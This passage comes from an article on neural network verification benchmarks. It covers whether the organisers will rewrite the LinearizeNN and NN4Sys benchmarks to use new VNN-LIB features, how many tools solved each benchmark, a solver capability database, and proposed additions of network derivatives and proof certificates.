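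The organisers will have to decide whether to rewrite the older benchmarks to use the new features. LinearizeNN could compare the network's output with its input directly, and NN4Sys could declare the same network twice for its monotonicity properties. Both benchmarks would then use the original networks, without the added parts. But fewer tools might be able to attempt them. In 2026, 11 tools solved at least one LinearizeNN instance and eight solved at least one from NN4Sys, compared with four and five on the two benchmarks that appear to use several network declarations. Results from before and after such a change would also be hard to compare.

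Before accepting a benchmark, the organisers could use the capability reports in the *VNN-LIB Solver Database* to check how many registered verifiers claim to support the features it needs. Other programs can query the database through a web interface.

The language may also change again. Roy and colleagues have received proposals to add derivatives of networks and a standard format for proof certificates. Derivatives would let a query restrict how quickly an output changes with an input. If the organisers eventually require proofs for *unsat* answers, a shared certificate format would let them check every tool's proofs with the same program.
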